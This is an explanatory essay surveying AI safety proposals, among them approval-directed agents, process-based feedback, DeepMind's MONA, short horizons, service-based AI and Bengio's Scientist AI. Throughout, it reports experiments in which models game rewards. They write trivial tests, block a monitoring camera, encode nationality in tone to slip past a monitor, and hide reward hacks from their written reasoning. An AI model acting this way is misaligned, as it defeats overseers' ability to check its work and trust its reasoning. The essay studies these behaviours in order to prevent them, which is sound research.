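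If the overseer is apathetic and rates actions after barely looking at them, Christiano expects the agent to become careless too, which somebody would soon notice. The agent would have no reason to hide the problem unless the overseer approved of hiding it. By contrast, the robot's objective counted a box as delivered once it left the drawer, so the robot went looking for empty desks.

The system should also be easier to shut down. It switches off if it predicts that its users would rate switching off more highly than staying on, even if it also predicts that staying on would serve them better.

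Ratings can still go wrong, much as a badly weighted reward can. In one of Christiano's examples, an AI thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and believes that the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer always gives the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying off has 0.01, so the AI crosses. If the overseer instead gives 0.995 for staying off a bridge that turns out to be sound, staying off has an expected rating of about 0.995, and the AI doesn't cross. So the overseer has to decide how much to lower the rating for unnecessary caution, much as the designer of a reward function has to decide how large the penalty for a collision should be.

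### The weaker of the two

An approval-directed agent takes an action only if the action looks good to both the agent and the overseer, so the weaker judge limits the quality of its decisions. If a chess program of this kind finds a winning sacrifice but predicts that its overseer would call the move a blunder, it plays a different move.

Christiano told his critics that the overseer could raise this limit by getting help from another AI. The overseer could also rate the program's choices about which lines of play to examine, instead of the final move. A program makes a huge number of these small choices, and if each were rated as though the overseer had thought about it for hours, the program could play far better than the overseer. Christiano was cautiously optimistic that an approval-directed agent could be about as useful as a goal-directed one, but his main concerns included whether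 it would be and whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without creating goal-directed parts inside it.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, objected that the agent still optimises an estimate of approval. A search for the highest-rated action can find actions that the overseer would wrongly approve of, or actions for which the estimate is wrong. He thought narrower kinds of imitation learning were safer in this respect.

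Shah asked why imitation would be any better, since an imitator copies people's mistakes and can also mispredict what people would do. Wei Dai answered that people mostly come up with actions within a familiar range, where their judgement is fairly reliable. If a robot badly overestimates the value of one action in 1,000, chosen at random, then comparing 1,000 actions gives it a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of these, which it will probably pick. The chance is 0.5 per cent if it considers only five things a porter might do.

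Christiano accepts that an agent could find actions that its overseer rates highly by mistake. He proposes applying approval to the agent's internal decisions too, so that it would search for a flaw in the ratings only if the overseer approved of that search. He also wants the overseer to be more capable than whatever process proposes the actions. This seems a reasonable condition for safety, but it means the overseer has to keep improving along with the agent. *Abstract approval-direction* adds that merely looking at a proposed action could distort a person's judgement.

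### Rewarding the steps

Process-based training applies a related idea by rewarding both the final result and steps that look sound. Early evidence came from school mathematics, where a student can reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, a 2022 paper by Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, compared training with feedback on the reasoning steps to training with feedback on the final answer. Both gave similar rates of wrong answers, and feedback on the final answer needed less labelling. But sound reasoning required feedback on the steps, or a reward model that imitated such feedback. The best results reduced the share of wrong answers from the previous best of 16.8 per cent to 12.7 per cent, and the share of right answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0 per cent to 3.4 per cent.

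A year later, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained reward models to pick the best of many attempted solutions to harder problems. A model trained on people's ratings of about 800,000 individual steps picked a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of problems, compared with 72.4 per cent for one trained on final answers. These scores no longer reflect what AI can do in mathematics, but they showed that feedback on steps can improve results as well as reasoning.

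A system can still learn to pursue the outcome when its steps are rated. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early step also earns credit for the rewards that follow it, so the system learns steps that look sound and set up a high score later, even if that score is wrong.

### Removing credit for later rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a method at Google DeepMind that removes this credit. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step $t$, training favours the action

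$$a_t = \arg\max_a \; \big[\, r^I(s_t,a) + r^A(s_t,a) \,\big]$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the expected total of all later rewards instead of $r^A$. With MONA, a robot could learn to call the lift before loading the last box because a porter expects this to help, but not because it happened to lead to a high score.

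The method targets *multi-step* reward hacking, which requires at least two steps, none of which is enough by itself. In the coding experiment, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program that had to pass them. Another model graded whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. This grade counted a tenth as much as passing the tests.

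Suppose a varied set of tests and a trivial set are both entirely correct, so each earns a reward of 0.1. If the program passes 70 per cent of the varied tests and all of the trivial ones, adding the share of tests passed brings the totals to 0.8 and 1.1. Ordinary training therefore teaches the model to write trivial tests. Under MONA, only the 0.1 counts at the first step, and it is the same for both sets, so training gives the model no reason to prefer trivial tests.

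The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and trained ten models with each method. After about 500 training steps, an ordinary model that had to sort a list wrote the same test ten times, each with a list that was already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. Across the runs, ordinary training led to higher scores on the models' own tests, but MONA did better on good tests that the models had not seen. (The researchers told the models to act as bad programmers at the start, because otherwise they had little left to learn. This may have affected what the models tried.)

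### Blocking the camera

In the gridworld experiment, an agent on a four-by-four grid is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the run when it sees a box go in. The agent gets 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each move, so it can score nearly twice as much by pushing one box in front of the camera and then pushing both boxes into the hole.

With MONA, the approval for each move came from the value that the move would have for an agent that pushes in only one box. Blocking the camera doesn't help such an agent, so it earns no approval. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from the data that the DeepMind team released, and adds a small experiment in which a program had to learn what to approve of:

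| Training | Agent blocked the camera and scored twice | Agent did the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best small run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

MONA might have worked only because it kept the agent from ever discovering the trick of blocking the camera. To check this, the DeepMind researchers started with an agent that always blocked it. MONA trained the agent to stop about as quickly as it had taught a new agent the intended task.

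The third row is less encouraging. The agent didn't cheat, but it usually failed at the task, which left it little chance to cheat. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. The low success rate could therefore come from the short training as much as from the learned approval. The exact approval in the second row came from a program that could already do the task properly, which a hospital would not have.

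### What MONA gives up

MONA almost always earns less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, because it doesn't optimise total reward. Farquhar and colleagues also tested it on invented loan applications. The model first summarised an application without mentioning nationality, then decided from its own summary. They arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, whereas income and expenses predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. With 1 point for each match and −1 for each mismatch, a model that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

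The system trained with MONA reached roughly this limit. The system trained the ordinary way exceeded it by writing gloomier summaries for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and the monitor did not catch this. Giving up the extra reward was clearly right here. In other tasks, the lost reward might come from a good strategy that the overseer doesn't understand. The researchers say AlphaGo's 37th move would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to learn with MONA.

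How much performance MONA loses depends on how good its overseer is. If the overseer's approval equals the future reward that an expert would get after each action, MONA provably does at least as well as the expert. If the expert is optimal, the resulting policy is too. MONA can therefore outperform imitation, but it cannot use foresight that its overseer lacks.

Letting an overseer look at results to improve its approval brings the original problem back. In one version of the loan experiment, the approval for a summary depended on the decision that a second, fixed model made from it. The model being trained learned to influence that decision through the tone of its summaries. The researchers therefore recommend that an overseer predict how useful an action will be, without observing what happens next. A prediction market could help the overseer see further ahead, but traders might notice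 the hidden nationality signal and correctly predict a high reward without mentioning why.

MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the coding task, a model could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. If a robot's whole morning of work counted as one step, MONA would offer no protection, so the designer has to make steps small enough for the overseer to judge.

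The method also does not guarantee good behaviour over many steps. It removes one way that training can reward a long scheme, but a model might pursue one for other reasons, such as a disposition it acquired earlier. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for future systems whose plans people can no longer check. For current systems, they prefer better monitoring and do not recommend MONA.

### Penalising written reasoning

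In the loan experiment, the monitor's penalty may have had little to do with why the model hid its reasons. The researchers once reversed the penalty by accident, so that the monitor rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still encoded nationality in its tone. The model probably tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training began.

A training run at Google gives better evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Over the course of training, words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. These figures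 come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

If the 26 per cent increase reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. In that case, unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. The 61 per cent fall therefore greatly overstates how much the model improved.

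In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, words about hacking appeared about equally often throughout. This suggests the penalty caused the change in wording, but it doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra hacking. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the effect could be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

A model's written reasoning is useful for monitoring only while the model has no incentive to disguise it. Rewarding sound reasoning, which is a natural step for someone who wants to reward a sound process, could create that incentive. Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. MONA would probably not have helped, because a model usually writes its reasoning and its answer in one response, which would count as one step. A developer who neither rewards nor penalises the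 reasoning can keep reading it for signs of cheating, but has to correct the cheating in some other way.

### A goal for one morning

Another option is to keep the goal but limit how far ahead the system pursues it. The hospital could score its robot only on what happens before nine o'clock, or give it one delivery at a time and have it stop after each.

Suppose the robot could spend twenty minutes today tampering with a scanner. It would make four fewer deliveries today, but its count would include one extra false delivery on every later day. Tampering would raise a score that covers thirty days by 25, because the robot gains 29 deliveries and loses 4, but it would lower a score that covers only today by 4.

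But the numbers would be the same if the robot spent those twenty minutes learning a new corridor that saves enough time for one more delivery a day. A robot scored only on today won't do that either, so the limit removes useful investments along with harmful ones, and someone at the hospital has to notice that the corridor is worth learning. Such a robot may also finish at nine with a flat battery, because its score doesn't depend on the afternoon.

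Farquhar and colleagues describe a compromise that would deal with the battery. The system optimises the rewards for the next $M$ steps, and the overseer judges the position it will be in afterwards:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=t}^{t+M} \gamma^{\,j-t}\, r^I(s_j,a_j)\right] + r^A(s_{t+M+1},a_{t+M+1})$$

The porter could then give a low rating to ending the morning with a flat battery. In the gridworld, a longer horizon generally made the agent better at its task but also more likely to block the camera. When the researchers changed the task so that blocking the camera took more boxes, and therefore more steps, longer horizons became safe. A designer would like to set $M$ just below the length of the shortest harmful scheme, but usually can't know that length.

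A shorter horizon doesn't always hurt performance. The researchers give a small example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points in total, while one that looks two steps ahead takes a path that looks better and earns −91. Similarly, an agent with a short horizon can take the first step of a harmful scheme by accident, because that step happens to earn an immediate reward. The researchers consider this much less dangerous than an agent that searches for such schemes.

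As Shah warns, a powerful system could still do a lot in a day, so limiting what the robot can reach, as well as how long it has, is a good way to reduce the damage. Training with a short horizon also may not produce a system that cares only about the short term. The CoinRun agent learned to go right even though its reward was for the coin, and a robot scored at nine each morning could similarly learn an aim that extends past that time. Stopping the robot between tasks gives people a regular chance to notice this, as long as they check more than whether the last box arrived.

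### Many narrow services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that highly capable AI could take the form of many services, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources. Some services would design and test new ones, so the whole collection could keep improving without any single agent pursuing a long-term goal of its own.

At the hospital, one service would predict how busy the lifts will be, another would suggest routes, and a third would check prescriptions. The designer specifies what each service receives and returns. People plan ahead by deciding which services to combine and which proposed plans to use. This makes testing easier, because an engineer can check the route service against a few thousand known routes, and a fault in that service need not affect the prescription checker.

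Services that are safe separately can be unsafe when connected. Suppose one service chooses the schedule with the most deliveries per hour, a second predicts when desks will be empty, and a third records a box as delivered when it leaves the drawer. Each does its task correctly. If the hospital connects them so that the schedule runs automatically, the robot will again leave boxes on counters during the shift change, although no service was designed to do that.

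Drexler responds to worries about agents by arguing that people can build them out of services but do not have to, and that they can use other services to examine a plan before anyone acts on it. In the example, a fourth service could predict how many boxes a nurse would actually receive. This helps if somebody thinks to ask for the prediction and is willing to wait for it, but people face the same pressure to remove such delays as they do with tool AI.

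General-purpose language models also make the proposed separation between services less clear, because the same model can plan the route, write the schedule and review both. A hospital can still treat each request as a separate service with its own limits, but if one model does all the work, it may miss its own mistakes when it reviews the schedule. Separately built services would be less likely to miss the same mistakes, though the hospital would have to build and maintain more of them.

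### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose removing goals from the most capable system altogether. Their *Scientist AI*, described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), explains and predicts but doesn't act, so people decide what to do about its predictions. One part generates theories to explain the data, and another answers questions by taking account of all the theories that remain plausible. The designer specifies how the system should learn from data and express uncertainty, but doesn't specify a result for it to bring about.

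One proposed use is as a guardrail on an ordinary agent. Before the agent acts, the predictor estimates the probability that the action $a$ will cause harm, given the data $D$:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, D) = \sum_h P(h \mid D)\; P(\text{harm} \mid h, a)$$

The sum runs over theories $h$. Suppose the robot is about to leave a box on a counter. The leading theory, with a probability of 95 per cent, is that a nurse is coming straight back, which makes the chance of harm 0.1 per cent. The other theory, with a probability of 5 per cent, is that the ward has closed for the day, which makes it 20 per cent. The weighted total is about 1.1 per cent, so a guardrail with a limit of 1 per cent stops the robot. A system that used only the most likely theory would have let the robot leave the box.

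An average can still understate the danger if an unlikely theory is true. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and colleagues derived bounds on the probability of harm under the true theory, which nobody knows. Their method looks for plausible theories that predict a high probability of harm. In the example, it might use the 20 per cent figure instead of the average. This is safer but blocks more useful actions, and the researchers described turning the bounds into a practical guardrail as an open problem.

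The hospital still needs something to deliver the medicine. Anyone could repeatedly ask the predictor which action would most probably get every ward its medicine by nine, then have a robot carry out the answer. Together they would form a goal-directed system, even though the predictor has no goal. If people build agents anyway and use the predictor to check them, the agents' safety depends on the quality of the predictions and on somebody's definition of harm. "Medicine goes missing" is easier to define than "the morning went well", but the designer still has to list the harms that matter.

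A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. If porters stop trying to reach a ward on time whenever the system predicts a late delivery, then "late" will always be correct, while "on time" might be correct only 90 per cent of the time. A system rewarded for accuracy after people have acted on its answers could therefore learn to predict "late". To avoid this, developers could train it only on outcomes that its answers could not have affected, and have it answer as if nobody would read the prediction. The porters would then have to work out for themselves how their response will change the outcome.
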